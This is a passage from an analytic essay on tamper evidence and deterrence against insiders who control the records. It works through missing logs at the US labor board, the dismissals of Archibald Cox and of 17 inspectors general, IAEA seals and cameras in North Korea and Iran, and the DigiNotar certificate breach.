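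A gap in the logs is stronger evidence of concealment when innocent gaps are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator initially puts the chance of concealment at 10% and thinks that someone hiding their access would leave a gap 90% of the time. If the agency's logging is poor enough to leave gaps in half of all weeks anyway, finding one raises the chance of concealment to only about 17%. If innocent gaps occur in one week out of a hundred, finding one raises it to about 91%.

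The other signs are weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. One badly tested script could have turned off monitoring, changed security settings and raised the bill. Berulis tried to rule this out by asking colleagues, and told NPR that nobody had been saving backups or moving data for a project that week. But an employee who had broken something by accident might have kept quiet about it. The lack of logs is a good reason to investigate, but it is too little to support a verdict. A judge could hardly presume that the logs were damaging, as in the FEMA case, before anyone had shown that they existed.

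### An alarm outside the agency

A hash chain would not have helped, because it protects only the entries already in the log. The board needed an outsider to notice when entries stopped. Suppose its systems had sent another agency a signed message every five minutes, giving the number of log entries so far and the latest hash. If logging had stopped at 10:00 on 5 March, the 10:05 message would have been missing or would have shown no new entries, and the other agency could have phoned to ask why.

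That would have made the explanations easier to tell apart. If the board's logging was generally poor, the other agency would already have received months of alarms. If an engineer had made a mistake, the board could have found the faulty setting and shown it to the other agency the same day. Someone hiding their access would have had to ignore the call or give an explanation that outsiders could check while the evidence was fresh. Berulis says one of the board's security tools let staff search only the last 30 days of raw data. They would have lost the ability to search the data from 5 March with it on about 4 April, ten days before he signed his declaration.

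An automatic alarm would also have been harder to cancel. In late March, according to Berulis, the board's head of IT security decided to report the matter to US-CERT, a federal team that responds to computer breaches. On 3 or 4 April the two learned of an instruction to drop it, though Berulis does not say who gave the order. If the automatic messages had gone to US-CERT, its staff would have known about the gap four weeks earlier.

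They might still have done nothing. An official could have blamed maintenance, and after frequent false alarms the staff would have learned to ignore them. US-CERT also belongs to the executive branch, whose head had ordered agencies to open their systems to DOGE. GAO would have been a more independent recipient because it answers to Congress.

A count of log entries would also not reveal a selective omission. If staff had kept no record of the new accounts but logging had otherwise continued normally, the messages would still have arrived on time with rising totals. Detecting the omission would require the cloud provider to tell an outside body whenever anyone created an account at the highest level.

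### The employee who noticed

Without an outside alarm, the evidence reached Congress through Berulis, who found the gap during his normal work. He was not assigned to watch for misuse by insiders. He told NPR that the board had lacked the money for insider-monitoring tools for years. In the deterrence condition, r is the chance that surviving evidence reaches a recipient. Here, r depended on whether one engineer happened to look and was then willing to report what he found.

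He describes the board's IT managers favourably. On 7 March he showed his evidence to the chief information officer, who agreed that case data was probably involved and set up a group of about ten people to improve the response to insider threats. The group met every Friday, closed a connection that was open to the public internet and moved money to better monitoring. It also concluded that it probably could not learn much more about what had already happened.

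He said that on 7 April, while he and his lawyers were preparing to report it outside the agency, someone taped a threatening note to his front door. The note referred to the disclosure and came with drone photographs of him walking in his neighbourhood. Whistleblower Aid said it did not know who was responsible, but speculated that the person could access the board's systems. NPR reported that law enforcement was investigating.

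Days after filing the complaint, Berulis had a minor accident near his home and found that someone had cut his car's brakes, according to Wired's account in beSpacific. Yona reports in *Musk, DOGE, and the Whistleblower's Lawsuit Over Cut Brakes* that Berulis sued Musk for defamation in April 2026 over a link Musk had shared on X on 19 April 2025, claiming that one of Musk's posts nearly had fatal consequences. These are Berulis's allegations, and they do not establish that anyone at DOGE or the board threatened him. But whoever was responsible, an employee who later finds a similar gap may say nothing after hearing his story.

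Most of the politicians who took up his case had little power to demand answers. Four of the seven members of Congress who requested GAO's report were the senior minority members of their committees, who generally cannot issue subpoenas on their own. *House Democrat Urges Labor Agencies To Preserve Records* (Morse, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 the top Democrat on the House education and workforce committee wrote to the NLRB and other agencies, urging them to preserve their records for the next Congress and warning that officials who unlawfully destroy documents could face criminal penalties. The letter may protect any emails, visitor lists and bills that survive from March 2025, but an official who prevented logging may have had no logs to destroy.

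## Dismissals that had to be made in public, 1973 and 2025

People can learn that a president has fired someone without consulting a log. The news spread within hours when President Richard Nixon fired the prosecutor investigating him in October 1973, and again when President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025. By contrast, Berulis spent weeks trying to work out whether anyone had done anything at the labor board.

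In both cases a rule limited how the president could remove officials, and a judge later found that the government had broken it. The rules could not stop a determined president, only make him act openly, and neither judge reinstated anyone. Nixon agreed to surrender the disputed evidence three days after the dismissal and resigned within ten months, whereas the 2025 dismissals have so far done Trump very little harm.

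### The order to dismiss Archibald Cox

In May 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, as special prosecutor for Watergate. The scandal had begun a year earlier, when burglars tied to President Nixon's re-election committee broke into the Democratic Party's offices. Richardson had negotiated Cox's terms with the Senate Judiciary Committee and issued them as a regulation. Cox could investigate the president and his staff, and could go to court to contest executive privilege, a president's claim to keep official conversations secret. The attorney general could remove him only for "extraordinary improprieties".

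That July, a grand jury subpoenaed nine recordings within a week of the news that Nixon had been taping his conversations, according to The American Spectator's *The 18½ Minute Gap in Watergate Recording*. Nixon fought the subpoena in court and lost. He then proposed that Senator John Stennis listen to the tapes and check a summary of them. Cox refused, and on Saturday 20 October Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss him.

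Nixon could not lawfully dismiss Cox himself and had to send the order through the Justice Department. Cox was the attorney general's appointee and did not serve at the president's pleasure, as Judge Gerhard Gesell held in *Nader v. Bork* (1973). Richardson resigned rather than carry out the order. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Popular accounts usually say he resigned too, but Gesell wrote that he was discharged. Robert Bork, the department's third-ranking official, then became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox the same day in a two-sentence letter, saying he did so "as instructed by the President". Three days later, Bork also revoked the regulation.

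The regulation thus gave two senior officials from Nixon's own party a chance to refuse the order, and they made their objections public by giving up their jobs.

### From the dismissal to *United States v. Nixon*

Protest telegrams poured into Washington. Members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon and bills to protect the investigation from him. Nixon still had to give up the tapes that the dismissed prosecutor had subpoenaed, and on 23 October his lawyer told the court that the president would hand them over.

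He also had to accept a new prosecutor. Leon Jaworski, a Texas lawyer, took the oath on 5 November under a regulation almost identical to the one Bork had revoked. The new regulation added that nobody could remove Jaworski, even for an extraordinary impropriety, unless the president first established that there was a consensus for it among specified congressional leaders.

Gesell ruled on 14 November that Cox's dismissal was illegal. Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner, had sued along with three members of Congress, and Gesell found that the members had a legal right to bring the case but Nader did not. The government admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety, and a department must obey its own regulations while they are in force. Revoking the regulation afterwards did not make the dismissal legal, because Bork had brought back nearly the same text within three weeks. Gesell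 called the manoeuvre "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox.

Gesell nevertheless declined to reinstate Cox, who had not joined the lawsuit and was going back to Harvard. Reinstatement would also have interrupted Jaworski's work. Gesell still ruled on whether the dismissal was legal because Congress was considering impeachment and new laws, and because the administration could dismiss Jaworski in the same way if he pressed too hard.

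In April 1974 Jaworski obtained a subpoena for recordings of 64 more conversations. This time Nixon fought the subpoena in court and left the prosecutor in place. His lawyers argued that courts could not settle a dispute within the executive branch. The Supreme Court rejected that argument on 24 July 1974 in *United States v. Nixon*, by eight votes to none. Part of its reasoning, which resembled Gesell's, was that the regulation gave the special prosecutor the power to contest the president's claim of privilege and bound the executive branch as long as it remained in force.

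On one of the tapes, recorded six days after the break-in, Nixon approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. He released the transcript on 5 August. Republican leaders in Congress told him he could not count on enough votes to survive a Senate trial, and he resigned on 9 August.

The rule on dismissing Cox did not deter Nixon from breaking it, but it probably did more to protect Jaworski. By the time Jaworski issued his subpoena, the House had voted 410 to 4 to have its Judiciary Committee investigate whether to impeach Nixon, so a second dismissal would have been far more dangerous for him than the first.

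### The gap in the tape

One of the recordings Cox had wanted was of a meeting between Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, on 20 June 1972, three days after the break-in. In November 1973 the court learned that a buzz had replaced 18½ minutes of their conversation. Haldeman's notes show that the two men discussed Watergate, and the buzz covers only that part of the meeting.

The court assigned six technical experts to find out how the erasure had happened and whether any of the original sound could be recovered, according to the Audio Engineering Society's *"Watergate" and Forensic Audio Engineering*. They testified in January 1974 that someone had pressed the recorder's "record" button at least five times, The Harvard Crimson reported. They also identified the machine as a Uher 5000 and thought it was probably the one Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, had used to transcribe the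 tapes. Woods had told the court that she accidentally erased about five minutes. Her account leaves more than 13 minutes unexplained, and a single accident is hard to reconcile with at least five presses of the button.

The experts could not establish who pressed the button or whether that person meant to destroy evidence. A recorder leaves the same marks on the tape whoever operates it. Nixon told a grand jury in June 1975, after President Gerald Ford had pardoned him, that the gap was an accident. He did not explain how it happened, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Watergate recording gap was an ‘accident,’ Nixon told jury*. Prosecutors never charged anyone over the gap.

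A committee that the National Archives consulted in 2000 agreed that recovering the erased conversation was highly unlikely and knew of no technique that would extract the sound without damaging the tape. The Archives still invited outsiders to try their methods on specially erased test tapes. After two tests, it gave up on recovering the conversation, as it announced in *Archivist Accepts Watergate Tape Panel Recommendations* (2003).

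The gap in the tape is a good example of tamper evidence that shows an erasure without identifying who made it. People could argue for fifty years about who that was, but Bork's letter made clear who had dismissed Cox and on whose orders.

### Seventeen inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. A president may remove them, but the Inspector General Act requires 30 days' notice to Congress. In his first term, Trump removed some of them and told Congress only that he had lost confidence in them. In 2022 Congress therefore added a requirement for "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime.

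On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed the 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes the email as two sentences long. Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had not been given notice or reasons. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for both "immediately". He had not replied eight months later, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

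Eight of the inspectors sued. According to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, the government replied that the statute did not require Trump to wait 30 days and that any such limit on his power to remove them was unconstitutional. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, supported the constitutional argument in a brief for Eric Soskin, a former inspector general. Twenty-nine Democratic senators filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

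On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors. To get their jobs back by court order, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that back pay or another ordinary legal remedy could not repair. In her view, they had lost only a notice period. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress his reasons and lawfully remove them 30 days later. At a hearing in March, she had also pointed out that he could put them on leave in the meantime.

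Reyes postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not require the president to have good cause for dismissing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that anyone who wields executive power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them at will.

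The inspectors' case raises a narrower question, because the president may remove an inspector general for any reason, provided he gives that reason to Congress. But *Slaughter* strengthens the government's argument that even a waiting period restricts the president too much. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for a ruling without a trial, and a conference was due in late August. The docket listed no appeal as of 22 July, although a party can usually appeal immediately when a judge refuses an injunction.

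### How an open breach helps people act together

Both presidents acted publicly, and a judge found a violation in each case. The courts gave the dismissed officials nearly the same relief, so the difference in outcome must come mostly from how other people responded.

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains when citizens resist a ruler's violations. In his model, the ruler stays in power as long as at least one of two groups of citizens supports him. A group that challenges him alone fails and ends up worse off for trying, so each group resists only if it expects the other to join. A ruler can exploit this by violating one group's rights and sharing the proceeds with the other. Weingast's remedy is for both groups to agree in advance which acts count as violations, for instance in a constitution, so that the same act prompts both to respond.

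James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) applies similar reasoning to elections. Each citizen sees only part of what a government does, so citizens struggle to coordinate a protest against bad performance. But everyone knows when an election is due and notices if the ruler cancels it. Subtle fraud gives people no such signal, but in Fearon's model the threat of protest can still restrain the ruler if independent organisations can detect the fraud and announce it.

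These theories depend on the difference between private and common knowledge. People have private knowledge of an act when each of them knows about it but cannot tell whether the others do. They have common knowledge when everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A hundred people who each receive a leaked memo separately have private knowledge of what it says, but they would have common knowledge if they all watched the same announcement together.

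A small example shows how much this can matter. The US Senate has 100 members and needs 67 votes to remove a president after impeachment. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose 85 senators object to something the president has done. A senator who joins a successful challenge ends up 1 point better off than by staying out of it, and one who joins a failed challenge ends up 3 points worse off. If q is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

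q × 1 > (1 − q) × 3,

which means that q must be above 75%. Each objector counts on their own vote and needs at least 66 of the other 84.

| How likely an objector thinks each of the other 84 is to join | Expected votes, including their own | Chance of reaching 67 | Does the objector join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 | Practically none | No |
| 80% | 68 | About two in three | No |
| 90% | 77 | Almost certain | Yes |

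If all 85 learn of the act from a leaked memo, each may think there is a 50% chance that any given colleague has seen it. That puts them in the top row at best, since a colleague who has seen the memo may hold back for the same reason. A dismissal on every front page gives the senators good reason to think that their colleagues know, though it makes them no angrier. They still have to judge how many will act. In the middle row, the expected votes are enough to remove the president, but a two-in-three chance is below the 75% they require, so none of them joins.

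Cox's dismissal gave members of Congress unusually good reason to expect one another to oppose Nixon. The Senate Judiciary Committee had helped write the regulation, which allowed Cox's removal on only one ground, and the government never claimed that this ground applied. Two Republican officials had lost their jobs over the order to dismiss him, so a Republican in Congress who opposed Nixon could expect not to be alone. Gesell later ruled that the dismissal was a violation, the kind of announcement that Fearon's independent organisations make, but the protest was already three weeks old.

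### When recipients are divided

Now suppose that only 47 senators object and the other 53 support the president. A challenge would fall 20 votes short even if every objector joined. All 100 senators know what the president did and that a challenge would fail, so the objectors have no reason to start one. The president may even gain from acting openly, because people who see the breach go unanswered will expect less resistance next time.

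That was roughly the position in 2025. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, with 53 seats in the Senate. One senior Republican signed the letter asking Trump for his reasons, but the Senate kept confirming replacements. By late September it had confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general at Veterans Affairs. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reported that she had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she would now investigate. The White House had called the dismissed inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", which invited Trump's supporters to see the breach as a justified purge of opponents. In 1973, Democrats held majorities in both houses, so Nixon's opponents needed to win over far fewer Republicans.

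The stakes also differed. Cox was demanding specific evidence about Nixon himself, and a final court order supported his demand. The 17 inspectors general covered many agencies, and no official of Richardson's rank is known to have resigned rather than carry out their dismissal. Trump could have dismissed them all lawfully by waiting a month and writing down his reasons, but the attorney general had no lawful way to dismiss Cox for insisting on the tapes. Many people may have found the 2025 breach less alarming. Two cases half a century apart are not enough to separate the effect of party control from that of the gravity of the violation.

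In the deterrence condition, openness brings p and r close to 1, because the evidence survives and reaches everybody. It does not ensure that a, the chance that recipients act in time, or L, the loss they impose, is high. The courts may impose little more than back pay for ignoring the notice rule, and the government would pay it, not Trump. Congress could impose a much larger loss, but only if enough of its members chose to.

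The dismissals also affected what evidence Congress would receive later, because inspectors general collect evidence from agency employees and report it to Congress. By September 2025 Trump had also replaced the acting heads of three inspectors' offices, which the law allows if the replacement already works in an inspector general's office. One of the three offices was at the Education Department, where René Rocque, as acting inspector general, had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts.

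A future president may not need someone like Richardson to dismiss a prosecutor like Cox. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court left open in *Slaughter* whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom a department head appointed, as Richardson had appointed Cox. If the courts decide that he can, a president could dismiss such a prosecutor with his own letter. The public would still see the dismissal, but no attorney general would have to choose between carrying out the order and resigning, and members of the president's party would lose the clearest sign that others on their side objected.

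## Seals and cameras in North Korea and Iran

A state that runs a nuclear plant controls its guards, locks and staff, so outsiders cannot keep it away from its own uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes, still puts seals and cameras in such plants. They restrain a government as the rules on dismissals restrained Nixon and Trump, because other people will find out if it overrides them.

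North Korea broke the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals in front of inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Iran had the agency remove 27 cameras in 2022, and it has kept inspectors out of its bombed enrichment plants since June 2025. Foreign governments learned of each step quickly, but they could not agree on a response that would reverse it.

### What the agency counts, and how quickly

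Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards. Inspectors look for diversion, which means removing nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), safeguards assure other countries that a state is keeping its promises and deter it from cheating "through the risk of early detection". The agency has no power to stop a diversion.

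The checks begin with accounts. A plant reports how much material it has received, shipped and stored, and inspectors compare the reports with its records and measure some of the material themselves. Measurements are never exact, so the agency raises an alarm only when the shortfall is too large to be a likely error. At a hypothetical plutonium plant where the errors have a standard deviation of 3 kg and the alarm is set at three standard deviations, 9 kg could go missing without being detected from the accounts alone, and that may be enough for a bomb.

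Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. Once they have measured a can of plutonium and sealed it, they only have to check that the seal is intact. Cameras film the storage rooms between visits. The aim is "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of where the material has been. Independent tests have found many seals weaker than their users assumed, which is a good reason to combine them with cameras and measurements.

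The agency focuses on the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it already had the factories and other components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
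| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Compounds of highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency bases its timeliness goals on these estimates, so the time it allows for detection should roughly match the conversion time: weeks for plutonium oxide, months for spent fuel and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may accept longer periods in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

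### The odds of a random inspection

Suppose a store holds 100 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wants one significant quantity has to empty four of them, and it fills those four with something else. An inspector who measures a random sample will catch the state if the sample includes at least one of the four. The agency's formula for the sample size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

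where N is the number of cans, D is the number the state must empty, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the agency is prepared to accept. For a 50% chance of detection, β is 0.5. Its fourth root is about 0.841, so n is 100 × 0.159, which rounds up to 16 cans. The agency also commonly uses detection levels of 20% and 90%, for which the inspector would need to measure 6 and 44 cans.

The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises a doctored can. If the state instead took 80 grams from every can, every can in the sample would be short, but only by 4%, which a rough measurement could miss. Inspectors therefore combine many rough measurements with a few precise ones.

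If the dummy cans stay in the store and the inspector draws a new sample of 16 each month, the state has about a one in eight chance of passing three inspections undetected. But converting plutonium oxide into bomb parts takes one to three weeks, so the second or third inspection could expose the theft after the parts were ready.

The IAEA says in its glossary that deterrence should grow with its ability to detect violations. But whether anyone acts on what inspectors find, and what the state then loses, depends on the agency's 35-country board and the UN Security Council. The board can report a violation to the council. A binding council decision requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026).

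### North Korea's request of December 2002

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear plants at Nyongbyon, and it received fuel oil while the freeze lasted. Agency seals and cameras showed that the plants stayed shut, and two inspectors lived at the site. Late in 2002 the United States said that North Korea had a separate weapons programme using enriched uranium. According to Dawn, the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union then moved to halt the oil. The seals at Nyongbyon could not have revealed the uranium programme because they covered only the frozen plants, just as a hash chain covers only events that someone logged.

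On 12 December North Korea told the agency that it would restart the plants. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and warned that it would otherwise act alone, according to a board report by the IAEA (2002). Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, replied the same day that this would breach the safeguards agreement and proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts.

Nine days later, North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled the cameras, the IAEA announced. It then removed the seals from a pond holding some 8,000 spent fuel rods. By 24 December it had also cut most of the seals at the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant, where workers could separate plutonium from the rods. Inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. According to a later IAEA account, the inspectors recovered the recordings from all 15 cameras.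 North Korea then ordered the inspectors out, and they arranged to leave on 31 December.

The evidence was very strong, since agency officials had seen the breach themselves and the agency had the recordings. But North Korea had announced the breach in advance and may have wanted the publicity. A government that hopes to bargain over its reactor gains something when other countries see it break the seals, so detection might even have increased G, the value of the act to North Korea.

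### Three years and nine months until the test

Senator Joe Biden said that North Korea could build four or five more weapons within months if it unsealed its canisters of spent fuel and began reprocessing the rods, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February, 62 days after North Korea asked the agency to remove the seals. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, 1,388 days after it cut the first seals.

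Those 1,388 days overstate the warning time, because a country can have a usable weapon long before it tests one. The agency estimates that turning spent fuel into bomb parts takes one to three months, so the rods could have become bomb parts between late January and late March 2003. To keep the plutonium in the rods, a response had to come within weeks, and the referral alone took up much of that time.

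The Security Council imposed no sanctions in response to the referral. From August 2003, six countries, including North Korea and the United States, held talks on ending the programme. The council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons five days after the test.

The governments involved had few options they were willing to use. China, which has a veto on the UN Security Council, preferred negotiation. South Korea had just elected Roh Moo-hyun, who had campaigned against pressure and sanctions. Bombing the reactor risked a war with a country whose artillery could reach Seoul. The fuel oil had been the most useful source of pressure, but its suppliers had moved to cut it off before North Korea touched a seal, so the threat of losing it no longer deterred North Korea from tampering.

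### Recordings that Iran kept under the agency's seal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's uranium enrichment and let the agency install more cameras than its ordinary safeguards required. Some monitored workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped applying these extra measures in February 2021 but let the cameras keep running. The recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seals, and the agency was to get access to them if Iran returned to the deal.

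Yoon's guards controlled both the phone server and its logs, whereas Iran could withhold the recordings but could not open the store without breaking an IAEA seal. The arrangement still depended on the cameras surviving. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj damaged some of them, and Iran later acknowledged removing them, as Karimi and Debre reported in *Iran’s nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. Some of the data was lost. The agency installed replacements in December but could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

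*Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022) reports that the agency's board censured Iran on 8 June 2022 for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency to remove the extra equipment. Inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitors over the next three days and sealed them in storage with their data.

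Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that the agency could tolerate a monitoring gap of no more than three to four weeks. His September report noted that more than twelve weeks had passed. Even if Iran handed over all its records and the stored recordings proved complete, he wrote, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges it had.

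The agency's inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and measured the enriched uranium produced there. The gap mattered because Iran could have made centrifuges that nobody counted and installed them at a secret plant, though the agency had no proof that it did.

### The break of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency halted its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety, according to a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day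 the board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026.

Before the first strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. It contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives about the same figure, ten weapons. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within weeks, but by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months.

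The agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the bombing. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that inspectors were due there on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began, and that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

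In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This meant it did not know whether Iran had diverted material, and it did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. Grossi had said in June that the stock was widely thought to be still near the Isfahan plant, where it was before the strikes. In October he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

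As with the missing logs at the US labor board, a gap is stronger evidence of wrongdoing when an innocent explanation is less likely. Iran says that the bombing made safe access to the sites impossible and that inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens more attacks. These are plausible reasons to keep inspectors out of a ruined plant, but they explain less well why Iran has not told the agency in writing what happened to the uranium. There is a possible innocent reason for that too, since a list of locations would help anyone planning another strike.

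The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding the violation, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. It had put off the referral three times, according to ABP Live. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any Council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts none. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September. In November, Iran's deputy foreign minister said they would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

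### Whether the seals failed

The seals at Nyongbyon arguably worked, because North Korea could not take the rods secretly. It had to expel the inspectors, and other governments knew about it within a day or so and could start to respond. The seals did not keep plutonium out of bombs, but no seal could have, and the agency never claimed otherwise.

The North Korean case fits the second reading better on detection. But the agency also claims to deter, and North Korea judged correctly that nobody would stop it. The seals gave other governments time, but those governments had no response that they could agree on and whose consequences they would accept.

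Both readings leave out that the seals, while intact, let North Korea prove for eight years that its plants were shut. Without that proof, the other side would have had little reason to keep sending oil. An insider who benefits from proving that he has complied will accept a seal. North Korea lost that benefit when the bargain collapsed, and the seals lasted only a few more weeks.

Recipients have sometimes acted. After the board referred Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The council suspended those sanctions under the 2015 deal, which was designed so that a veto could not block their return. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. In the deterrence condition, this rule greatly increased a, the chance that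 recipients act. The sanctions returned in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections, but they did not bring the inspectors back, perhaps because they added little to the losses Iran had already suffered from American sanctions and recent bombing.

Israel and the United States considered military action an acceptable response, and they took it. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. This timing does not show that the findings caused the attacks, and governments plan such campaigns long in advance. But Iran has accused the two countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. If other governments come to believe that inspections help their enemies choose targets or justify an attack, they will have a reason to refuse seals and cameras even when they have nothing to hide.

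## Public logs of web certificates

The inspectors who watched North Korea break its seals had to leave the response to governments that could not agree on one. Browser makers can act on evidence themselves. If a company that issues web certificates abuses or neglects that job, a browser maker can program its browser to reject the company's certificates, and the company's customers then have to get certificates elsewhere.

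Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of web certificates, helped to end Symantec's certificate business. The logs also held twelve wrongly issued certificates for an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, but more than 18 months passed before anyone reported the problem.

### How any authority can vouch for any site

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The site also proves that it holds the matching secret key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and is supposed to check first that the applicant controls the name. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to an authority in its root store, a list of authorities it trusts.

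In general, any authority on the list can vouch for any site, so one careless authority can put every site at risk, including those that buy their certificates elsewhere. Suppose the bank buys its certificates from authority A, and authority B signs one for the bank's name and gives it to a criminal. If he can also intercept a customer's traffic, he can pose as the bank, and the customer's browser will show nothing unusual. The bank may never find out, because it has no dealings with B.

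The certificate authority is the insider here. It holds its own signing key, so outsiders can't stop it from signing a false certificate.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder entered its outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip*, a report for the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

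DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over. He had full administrative rights, and someone had deleted or manipulated database records. Investigators could use a suspicious entry as a clue, but they could not conclude from a lack of such entries that nothing had happened. The intruder could also have issued certificates that matched genuine ones in almost everything except the key, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

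DigiNotar's staff discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test and it found certificates that did not match the office records. They revoked the false certificates they knew about, hired a security firm and believed by the end of July that they had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling customers or the authorities.

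One of the certificates they had missed covered Google's websites. On 28 August a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum that his browser, Chrome, was blocking access to Google. Chrome had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates. Other browsers lacked this check, and most other sites had no similar protection. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after it first learned of the break-in. By then an attacker had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. That estimate is based on the 298,140 internet addresses used to check with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid.

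The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, within days of the disclosure. Most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. In the deterrence condition, a and L were both high, but r was low because until late August DigiNotar held most of the evidence, and disclosing it would ruin the company. If DigiNotar had been required to publish every certificate somewhere beyond its control, Google could have found the false one without DigiNotar's help.

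### From submission to the browser's check

The DigiNotar case helped to motivate Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe an experimental revision of the original protocol. For a typical certificate, the process runs as follows:

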